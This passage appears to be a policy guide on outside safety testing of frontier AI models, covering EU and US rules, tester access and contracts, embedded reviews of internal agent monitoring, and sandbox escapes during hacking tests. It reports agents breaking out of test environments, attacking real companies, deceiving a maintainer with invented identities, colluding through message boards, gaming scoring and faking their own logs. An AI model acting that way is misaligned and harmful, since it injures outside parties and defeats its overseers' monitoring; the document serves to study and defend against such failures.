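The EU Code goes further than the American framework by making outside testing the default for companies that sign it. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Signatories must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale hacking; and harmful manipulation. Both the company's own staff and independent outside evaluators must test the model for these risks.

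There are two exceptions. A company doesn't need outside evaluators for a risk on which its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. It may also go ahead without them if it searched early (the Code's example is a public call open for 20 business days) and found no one qualified. In that case, it must treat the missing tests as an additional source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

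Evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and proper information security. They must also be independent of the developer in their finances, operations and management. The Code doesn't explicitly ban developers from paying evaluators, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would have trouble meeting that condition.

Small companies get no general exemption from outside testing. They can ask the EU's AI Office for support or resources, and the Code allows them simpler ways to comply with some other duties. The lack of a general exemption is sensible if a small company has built a dangerous model, because the company's size doesn't make the model safer. But the company may struggle to find an evaluator that the largest developers haven't already booked.

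The main weakness is that the company itself decides whether an exception applies. It has to justify that decision in a report to the AI Office, normally by the day it puts the model on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit an interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim report must explain why the company judged the risks acceptable, but it doesn't have to explain why no outsider tested the model, so the AI Office might not learn about a doubtful exemption until three weeks after release.

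Updating a model with further training, new tools or more computing power per answer can undermine the company's earlier reasons for considering it safe. If a deliberate change materially undermines those reasons, the Code requires the company to complete a new assessment before releasing the change, even if the company calls the new version minor.

### State laws and company promises

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the higher American threshold, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish their approach to catastrophic risks, including their use of outside assessors, and report how far outside evaluators were involved when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model.

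The law doesn't require a company to use outside evaluators, and a developer that reports little or no outside involvement can still release its model. But the law does make a lack of outside testing visible, which may embarrass a company into arranging some. A developer operating in Illinois should also check the current text and status of that state's SB 315.

Companies' own policies leave even more room for judgement, as do the words "as appropriate" in the Seoul pledge. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which governs its models' most dangerous capabilities, OpenAI promised independent evaluation "when available and feasible" for releases that it decided needed deeper testing. Companies have honest reasons for such wording, since they can't promise the services of specialists who may be busy, but it makes it almost impossible for an outsider to show that a company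 has broken its promise.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares developers' safety practices, found large differences between companies' policies on audits. According to its *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), OpenAI's framework required regular independent security audits for models with "High" capability. Those audits examine whether the company protects the model, not what the model can do. Another framework mentioned auditing only as an example of a possible safeguard, two didn't mention it, and some developers had published no framework.

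A more useful promise would be tied to an event that outsiders can recognise. A company could commit to outside hacking tests whenever a model beats its predecessor by a stated margin or gains the ability to run programs unattended. If no tester was available, the company would say so publicly and explain why it was releasing the model anyway.

### Three models under the same rules

Suppose a large American developer uses 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a new closed model that is the strongest available. Three months later, it releases a minor update that writes slightly better and can work unattended on a computer for longer. A small security company takes an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, trains it further on records of successful break-ins, and plans to publish the resulting model.

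The new frontier model warrants thorough testing on all five signals. The update used little additional compute and is similar to its predecessor, which suggests a lighter check, but it works unattended for longer, which changes the setting in which it is used. Testers should repeat the tests of hacking and long tasks, and can probably rely on the earlier biology results after a quick comparison.

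The security model is harder to judge. If its base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, that training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the EU threshold, and fine-tuning added very little. Its general ability is also modest. But it is designed for hacking, and the company won't be able to withdraw it after publication. A short, specialised examination before then makes sense. Testers should compare the model with its base model and with the best hacking tools already available to download. If it performs much better than both, the company should delay publication and arrange a longer examination.

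The rules lead to quite different results:

| | New frontier model | Minor update | Small open-weight security model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework, as reported | Probably qualifies for voluntary review | Unclear | Exempt |
| EU Code, for a company that has signed it | Outside evaluators required, unless none can be found | Exempt for unchanged risks, but perhaps not for hacking | Normally outside the Code |
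| California's SB 53 | Developer must report how far outsiders were involved | New report if the modification is substantial | Below the compute threshold |

None of the three covers the security model, even though the US order was meant to address hacking ability. The model's score on the classified benchmark might be high enough to qualify, but the framework reportedly exempts it because its parameters are public. It falls below the compute limits because it is small.

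European and US rules differ even more clearly on strong open-weight models. If a developer trained one with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the EU Code would normally require outside evaluators, SB 53 wouldn't apply, and the US framework would exempt the model regardless of its abilities. A developer that sells in both markets can't assume that approval under one set of rules means it has met the other. The practical course is to choose tests based on the model's risks, then check whether any applicable rules require more.

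### Models in use before release

Most of these rules are timed from the release date, but a model can do harm before then. Developers often let their own staff use a new model for months before customers can. During that time it may write code for the company's systems and help build its successor, sometimes with weaker safeguards than the public version will have. Nolan notes that an unreleased OpenAI model was partly responsible for the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

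The US framework addresses this period of internal use late, if at all. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testers then examine nearly the same version that customers will get, which makes the results more relevant to the product, but staff may already have been using the model for a long time. During the 30-day review, the company would have to keep the model in a secure environment, log who uses it and limit employees' access. If those restrictions are needed for safety, they would do more good at the start of internal use than in its last month.

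The EU Code requires light testing during development, but developers must finish the full assessment, including the work of outside evaluators, only by the day the model goes on the market. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but doesn't require any outside testing for it.

If outside testers do their entire examination at the start of internal use, the model may change so much before release that they have to repeat most of it. Early access also exposes an unfinished model to more people. A developer could instead arrange a short outside test of how well the model can hack and work unattended before giving it to large numbers of staff, then a full examination of the version it intends to release. Between the two tests, a large jump in ability or a new permission to change the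 company's own systems would be a reason to bring the testers back early.

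## Choosing testers and agreeing on access, time and terms

A developer that wants outside testing has few testers to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on independent safety tests of frontier models. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff. A developer that starts looking a month before launch may find that all the suitable testers are busy.

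### Who should test what

The entries below describe the usual case, and individual organisations differ.

| | Main expertise | Security clearance | Independence | Cost to the developer | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Weapons, hacking, attacks on safeguards | Yes, where the work needs it | No stake in the product, but governments set their priorities | Mostly staff time | Limited by state secrecy and company confidentiality |
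| Non-profits | Long unattended tasks, deception, biology | Ask, and don't assume it | No stake in the product, but they need access again next time | A fee, or only access and free use of the model, as with METR | Depends on the contract |
| Security firms | Hacking, attacks on safeguards | Varies by firm | The developer is usually the client | A fee | Depends on the contract, which is often confidential |
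| Rival developers | Large training experiments, model behaviour | Varies | A commercial interest in the result | Staff time and legal advice | By agreement between the companies |

A government institute is the obvious choice when testers need secret knowledge to judge an answer, for example about nuclear weapons. METR has the most experience testing how long a model can work unattended, and Apollo Research has specialised in testing for deception. A security firm suits a company that wants to know whether customers can get past its chatbot's filters. Rival developers are most useful for repeating an expensive training experiment, but they are the hardest partners to arrange because of legal doubts about sharing unreleased models.

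Some questions need several kinds of expertise. Brundage and colleagues recommend that one lead organisation hire specialists for the parts it can't do and take responsibility for the whole result. Otherwise each specialist may assume someone else has covered the gaps.

The developer also has to decide what kind of work it wants. The Frontier Model Forum describes several kinds, which find different faults:

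- **Repeating a test** shows whether a result was an accident of the original set-up. Testers need a nearly identical model, the exact wording of the questions and the scoring rules. This is most useful for a surprising result, or one just below a level that the developer considers dangerous.
- **Reviewing the method** can reveal that a test measures the wrong thing, such as general microbiology instead of the skills needed to make a weapon. It is most useful early, while the developer can still change the test, but it won't catch mistakes made in running it.
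- **Reviewing the whole argument** checks whether the evidence supports the decision to release. Reviewers might notice that the company has treated a lack of evidence of danger as proof of safety. They work from documents, so they are unlikely to discover a new attack.
- **Testing with the outsider's own methods** can reveal risks that the developer never considered. It takes longer, and its quality depends heavily on the tester.

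If the model may be dangerous, a review alone is not enough, and somebody outside the company should also test it directly.

### Three levels of access

Testers who report that they examined a model before release may have had very different access to it. One may have sent it questions for four days, while another retrained it and read the developer's internal reports. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three access levels to make such differences clear. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

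| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Send requests and read answers, including from reduced-safeguard versions; read the model's reasoning; switch filters on and off | Train the model further on the tester's own data; see the probability of each word; see how filters respond | Inspect and change the model's internal workings; choose the goal of further training; test the filters separately |
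| **Information** | The developer's standing instructions to the model, its tools, topics in its training data, its safeguards, and statements about internal tests | Detailed methods of the internal tests | Full internal reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data, and the settings at which filters act |
| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
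| **What testers can conclude** | Whether there are obvious dangers or weaknesses | How capable the model is and how well its safeguards work, with more confidence | The same, with the best chance of finding hidden abilities or deliberate underperformance |
| **Suggested use** | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in ability | Exceptional gains, or a release decision that depends on the result |

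AL1 testers can prove that a dangerous ability exists by getting the model to show it. If they fail, they can't be sure whether the model lacks the ability or they asked in the wrong way.

AL2 reduces this uncertainty. Suppose a model complies with a dangerous request 2% of the time and otherwise refuses. A tester who can only read its answers needs about 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it comply at least once (0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.05). If the first word of the answer determines whether the model refuses, a tester who can see the probability of each possible first word needs only one request to find the 2% chance of compliance. Further training can also bring out abilities that ordinary requests miss. This is particularly important for open-weight models and any others that customers will be able to retrain.

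At AL3, testers can look for hidden abilities inside the model instead of waiting for them to appear in its answers. The evidence that this works comes from open-weight models, where researchers with full access found harmful behaviour that questioning had missed. As far as Charnock and colleagues could tell, no outside tester had yet been given this access to a closed model.

They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" of the largest developers. That may be too optimistic, because they cite kinds of access that developers gave to different people at different times, in some cases as early as 2022. But they relied on public information, so some testers may already have had better access under confidential agreements.

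They also believe the EU Code requires at least AL1. The Code specifies only "appropriate" access, so this is their interpretation. It still gives testers a specific level to ask for, and many have had much less access than that.

#### Reduced-safeguard versions and reasoning traces

A reduced-safeguard version shows what someone could do with the model after getting past its refusals, but not how hard that is. Testers who want to test both therefore need the release version too. They also need good security, since a dishonest tester could use the reduced-safeguard version to plan a real attack.

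Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Testers can use it to see whether a model failed because it misunderstood the task, decided to refuse, or chose to do badly. They should ask for the original trace for every request. Brundage and colleagues note that some developers have shared only selected examples, which makes it hard to investigate an unexpected answer.

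A harmless-looking reasoning trace is weaker evidence than a suspicious one. If a developer's training penalises certain thoughts, the model may stop writing them down without changing what it does. Testers should ask the developer whether any part of training rewarded or penalised the reasoning itself.

Deeper access to a model and information about it can't fully replace each other. For example, if testers can only ask the model questions, a complete list of its training data won't help them much in finding a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase sets off.

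### How long testers get

Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Under the EU Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outsiders longer than that, although UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025 continued for months.

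In one to three weeks, testers can run their existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually don't have time to design new tests, build software suited to the model or repeat a test that went wrong.

Giving testers more time delays the release, and the developer may keep changing the model while they work. If the model changes, the testers should repeat the most important tests on the final version.

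The number of days of access can also overstate how much testing is possible if the developer limits how fast testers can send requests. For example, a test with 50 tasks, each run 20 times with 30 requests per run, needs 30,000 requests. If the developer allows 10 requests a minute, the test takes 50 hours, or 100 hours if two teams share that limit equally.

Brundage and colleagues describe very low request limits as a common obstacle. They also report faults that appeared only after hours of testing, updates that made earlier results useless, and companies that switched to a weaker version without notice when their systems were busy. An agreement on time should therefore guarantee a fixed version of the model and a minimum number of requests per minute, and name an engineer who will respond when something breaks.

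### Terms to settle in advance

Developers and testers usually negotiate each agreement separately and keep it confidential. The AI Evaluator Forum is trying to establish common minimum conditions. METR, SecureBio, the research institute RAND and five other organisations founded it in December 2025. Under its first standard, AEF-1, testers must have enough access to examine the property they are testing and must be free to choose their methods. Their payment must not depend on the result, and they must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

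*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses contract terms in more detail. It mainly covers reviews inside a company, but most of the same questions arise in an ordinary test.

**Scope.** Before the first test, the agreement should state which risks and which version of the model the testers will examine, and how they will judge the results, so that neither side can redefine success afterwards. Testers also need a way to pursue something unexpected. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the developer grant any relevant request for more access unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and tell the testers that reason. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses without good cause.

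**Payment.** Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit at the lowest of their four assurance levels costs $300,000 to $600,000 and takes several weeks to a few months. The next level might cost $1 million or more. A narrow test of one ability should cost less. The contract should specify who pays for computing as well as staff, since repeating a long test can be expensive.

**Confidentiality.** Testers also need to protect their questions, because if a developer trains its next model on them, that model's score on them will mean little. The developer should promise not to look at, keep or train on the questions and answers without permission, though companies have often declined to guarantee that they won't train on them.

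A confidentiality agreement can't prevent a court from demanding documents. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a US federal court ordered the company to hand over a security consultant's report. The contract should therefore set out how each side will tell the other about a legal demand. It should also preserve the testers' right to report wrongdoing and include a promise from the developer not to sue them for good-faith work within the agreed scope.

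**Redaction.** Developers have good reasons to remove some details from testers' reports, such as instructions for getting past a filter. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed limiting redactions to four kinds of information: security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive, or confidential to a third party. Under his proposal, a company couldn't remove a finding just because it was embarrassing. "Commercially sensitive" could still cover a lot, so testers should be free to say whether a redaction affects their conclusions.

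**Publication.** The options range from publishing nothing to publishing a detailed report. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends as much openness as possible by default, with enough detail for readers to judge the quality and limits of the work. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause, which would let the developer keep the findings private but not the fact that a review took place. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the public would be least likely to see the worst results. If a developer insists on one, the contract should at least let the testers announce that the company used it.

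**Incident notice.** Testers should tell the developer within an agreed number of hours if a password is stolen or a model acts outside its test environment. The developer should tell testers about serious incidents, failed safeguards and changes to the model, which testers often have no other way to learn about.

**Escalation.** A serious warning can stay with the team whose work it criticises. Charnock and colleagues recommend sending findings to a named senior employee responsible for safety, and taking unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. In exceptional cases testers could go to a government agency, though fewer companies may volunteer for outside testing if the contract allows this.

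### Working inside the company

Most outside testers connect to a model over the internet. They can learn what it does in their tests, but very little about how the developer uses it, what permissions it has or whether anyone reads the alerts it sets off. Embedded assessments are meant to fill this gap by having testers work inside the company. The testers typically work in the developer's offices, use its computers and have the same kind of access as employees who do comparable work.

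METR carried out the first such exercise in March 2026, when one of its employees spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about, and Anthropic fixed one of them in less than a day. According to METR, some of the weaknesses would have been very hard to notice without detailed knowledge of the company's systems. This supports the case for having testers work inside the company. But one person examined only part of the monitoring, so the exercise couldn't show how well Anthropic controlled its agents overall.

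The second was an investigation after the fact. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, spent six days at OpenAI examining how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face break-in. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI agreed to further visits after the investigators asked how it had compiled its data and requested a fuller set of transcripts. Remote investigators could have made the same requests, but probably with more delay.

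The investigators still couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except for an agreed description of the work and its terms. The investigators explained how significant the redactions were, but readers had to trust their account.

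The chief executives of both companies have since promised more. Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators with continuing access, desks and company laptops. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed only general support.

OpenAI has already hosted another exercise. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring misaligned behaviour and found several new weaknesses. Outsiders have now found previously unknown faults in the internal monitoring of both companies, which suggests that similar faults are likely at developers that have never allowed such a review.

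#### Seven choices

Charnock and colleagues identify seven choices that developers and evaluators have to make:

| Choice | Options | Their recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Many areas of the company's work | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on those agents, and whether models behave as intended |
| Sources of information | Computer systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access of employees who do similar work |
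| Length | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| Timing | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | Extra investigations after incidents or major changes |
| Terms | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all four before starting |
| Publication | From nothing to a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
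| Escalation | From no procedure to a government agency | A senior safety employee, then the board |

The most demanding recommendation is a continuous presence, which some industries already have. The US nuclear regulator places at least two resident inspectors at every power plant, and bank supervisors work permanently inside the largest American banks. The comparison is reasonable because AI companies change their models and internal tools so often that a three-week review can soon be out of date.

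Staffing may be a bigger obstacle than company secrecy. If an organisation with 30 employees placed two at each of four developers, more than a quarter of its staff would be unavailable to test new models elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues accept shorter, repeated visits as a temporary solution, and this is probably the realistic place for most evaluators to start.

Evaluators based permanently at a company can also become less independent, because they get to know and like the people they are assessing. Rotating them would help, but each replacement would have to learn the company's systems from scratch. An easier safeguard is to have colleagues outside the company check their findings.

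In interviews, staff may mention concerns that never reached a written report, but they may also be more careful about what they say to an evaluator. Evaluators need to compare what staff tell them with documents and their own tests.

Developers worry that outside evaluators will see trade secrets or find something that damages the company in court. They can reduce the risk to trade secrets by requiring evaluators to use company laptops, work in supervised rooms and wait before joining a competitor. The legal risk is partly unavoidable, because a review that could never embarrass the company would be of little use. Voluntary reviews are also somewhat unfair to the companies that agree to them, because those companies reveal faults that more secretive rivals can hide.

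### A periodic report on several companies

An outside review can cover several companies and doesn't have to be tied to one launch. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It combines tests of models that the companies shared, tests of public models, and the results of the exercise at Anthropic. The companies also answered a detailed questionnaire about their models, their internal use of AI and their monitoring.

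METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It asked whether the agents had the means, the motive and, despite the safeguards, the opportunity to do this, and concluded that they plausibly had all three. It also considered how well such a deployment could withstand different levels of security and monitoring.

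This approach has advantages over testing at launch. METR could examine powerful models that the companies used internally and might never release. It could also ask four developers the same questions without having to meet a launch date. The companies allowed it to publish without their approval, which gave it more freedom than it had in the later investigation at OpenAI.

The report still relied partly on what the companies told METR. It also leaves out some supporting details without marking every omission. A report on February and March doesn't cover the risks of a model that appears in June, so a developer whose new model might help someone make a biological weapon still needs to have it tested before release.

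METR also uses a less demanding method, reviewing a developer's own risk assessment. Brundage and colleagues describe an early example, METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In October and November 2026, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings and on automated research. Such reviews can follow a regular schedule and require fewer people than an embedded assessment, but they begin with the questions the company chose to answer.

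### Staying independent

A tester that wants to examine a developer's next model has a reason not to upset the developer, even if nobody threatens it. If a critical report leads to bad publicity, the company may choose somebody else next time, and the tester knows this while writing. Brundage and colleagues point to the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients, and testers of frontier AI have even fewer.

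The developer's own staff can face a similar conflict, because testers rely on them for explanations and for warnings about what to examine. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation found that they had broken company rules on handling sensitive information.

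The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

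The public statements aren't enough to determine who is right. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the case may make other employees more cautious about helping outside testers. Developers can reduce that effect by stating in the contract which employees may speak to the testers, what they may share and through which channels. Employees who follow those rules could then show that they had written permission.

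#### Accreditation and pooled funding

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several levels and separate qualifications for specialised fields. They also want a body that inspects the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for careless work, which would give auditors a reason to resist pressure from clients. Accreditation would also help developers with no experience of AI testing find a competent auditor. However, auditors may learn to satisfy a checklist that becomes outdated as the models change.

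Brundage and colleagues would also limit how much of its income an auditing firm can earn from one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15%, but AI auditors might need a higher one because there are so few frontier developers. Personal investments are another difficulty, because many of the best-qualified people own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs.

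Several proposals would stop developers from paying their testers directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the largest developers put money into a shared AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the companies together and provide the first money. Testers paid by the fund would have less to fear from angering any one developer. But the Forum is the developers' own industry body, so they could still influence who gets money unless independent people decided.

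Insurers could pay instead, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Other possibilities are regulators, business customers or a levy on the whole industry. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one of these, because there is little evidence about how well they work.

None of these payment schemes would guarantee testers access to models. METR already refuses payment for its evaluations, but it still can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. A standing agreement covering several future models would help more, especially if the developer could end it only with long notice and a published reason.

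## Keeping tests from reaching the outside world

Most tests do little damage if they go wrong, but a hacking test can harm people outside it because it combines a model that may be very good at hacking, safeguards that the developer has weakened, and an instruction to attack something. Testers also repeat these tests thousands of times, so even rare behaviour is likely to appear. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that hacking tests favour models that persistently probe their surroundings and work around obstacles. Such a model can easily end up working around the limits of the test environment too.

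Testers therefore run the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The safest sandbox has no internet connection, but real attackers use the internet to find tools and look up known flaws, so a model without it may seem less dangerous than it is. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the security firm Irregular, describes controlled internet access as "at times critical for realistic evaluations". A common compromise is to let the model download software from an internal server. This reduces the risk, but if that server can reach the internet, the model could use it to get out of the sandbox.

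Three failures came to light in July 2026. UK AISI had given its test internet access on purpose, and Irregular's test had it by mistake. OpenAI had blocked access, but its agents broke through.

### UK AISI's open test

UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that models try to break into. The developers' filters against hacking were off, and the models had internet access so they could download tools.

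Between 25 and 28 July, agents took action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It used several invented identities to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run. OpenAI reports that the agent used an access token another company's agent had left in public, and made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet, though the server didn't work as intended.

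By these figures, Mythos 5 left the test in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

On 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. The behaviour had started three days earlier, but the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

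The instructions named the simulated networks as targets and ruled out several other systems, but they didn't explain what the agents could use the internet for. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. These flaws are only part of the explanation, because some agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed.

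The programmer Simon Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and disabled filters. The institute accepts part of this criticism, because it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. But it was surprised that the agents deceived real people without being asked to. It doesn't know how far the agents understood that their actions were real, and it has found no evidence of real-world harm.

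The institute is now adding detailed network limits to its cyber ranges, monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and checks that each task can be solved. Staff must also justify internet access each time. The institute notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and contacted others affected. It also plans an independent review by METR.

### Irregular's misconfigured test

One of Irregular's tests measured whether a model could help a malicious employee reach a company's private database. Irregular invented the company's name, but it matched a real internet domain. The model's instructions included both the company's name and the addresses of the simulated targets.

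Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but it did have access. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and broke into it. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In each run, Claude eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but it didn't stop.

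Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes two other cases in Irregular's environment. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it found evidence that the company was real.

Mythos 5 had correctly reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged. The false statement that it had no internet access may have contributed to that conclusion.

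Nobody noticed any of this at the time, and the earliest case dates from April. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. By the next day it had found all the cases, which were six of 141,006 runs. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached hadn't detected the intrusions. OpenAI and Meta later disclosed similar break-ins during Irregular's tests, and Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

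Checking a small sample of records would probably have missed the problem. A reviewer who read a random 1% of Anthropic's runs would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six (1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06).

OpenAI says the cause was a misconfiguration, while Anthropic says it was a misunderstanding with Irregular. A source quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* said that the internet access was there to make the tests realistic, but that the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. These accounts may be compatible, since one company could have allowed the access deliberately while another considered it a mistake.

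Irregular's explanation of the matching name is also unclear. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, notes that the firm mentions human oversight, the obscurity of the real domain, and the possibility that new domains appear after a test is built. The cause matters because repeating the name check before every run catches new domains but won't help much if the check itself is poor.

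Irregular disabled the test, added safeguards and expanded its manual review of what models do. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules for testers.

### OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. In each task, an agent had to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. The agents had separate sandboxes, but they all downloaded software from the same internal server, which could reach the internet.

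The agents found ways to leave each other messages on that server. They also exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure using flaws in the company's systems and passwords and access tokens they had found online.

METR investigated with Redwood Research, under the terms described in the previous section. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

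Many of the agents had tasks that couldn't be solved as intended. They had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but expected the scoring program to check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and secondarily to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check the method, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

The agents also experimented with falsifying their own records. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained faked commands or results. All the examples they found were small tests, though they might have missed more sophisticated ones. Testers therefore need a separate record of network traffic that the agents can't alter.

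OpenAI's technical report describes several chances to stop the agents earlier:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A security alert led staff to ExploitGym agents scanning the research network. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- **5 July:** After the server failed, staff discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The agents were back online the next day.
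- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that it had been the victim of a break-in. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.
- **19 July:** Another alert started the investigation that linked OpenAI to the break-in a day later.

The managers handling the July server failure didn't know how significant the message board was. By then OpenAI had several pieces of the explanation, but nobody had put them together.

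OpenAI has since strengthened its sandboxes and restricted internet access. It also monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models during tests and training that involve tools. Staff must pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*.

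OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This estimate may be too optimistic for future incidents, because OpenAI used its knowledge of this one to improve the monitoring.

### Shared causes

Unclear boundaries contributed to the incidents at UK AISI and Irregular. Anthropic's instructions set no limit on where Claude could look for the flag, and UK AISI's instructions said too little about the internet. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if the connection is open by mistake, when the old wording would mislead the model. Clear instructions aren't enough on their own. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that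 the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway.

People also relied on assumptions they never checked with each other. Anthropic believed Irregular's environment was offline. At OpenAI, one team knew about the message board while another repaired the server without understanding its importance. A contract between companies wouldn't have solved the problem at OpenAI, because it arose inside the company.

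Real attacks are also hard to spot in the records of a hacking test, which are full of simulated ones. Irregular found real incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of real attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. In 100,000 runs with 10 real attacks, it would raise about 1,010 alarms, of which about 10 would be real.

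Monitoring where the traffic goes would help, because traffic leaves the test network when a model attacks a real company instead of a simulated one. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that he would have expected Irregular to solve its monitoring problem before selling such tests.

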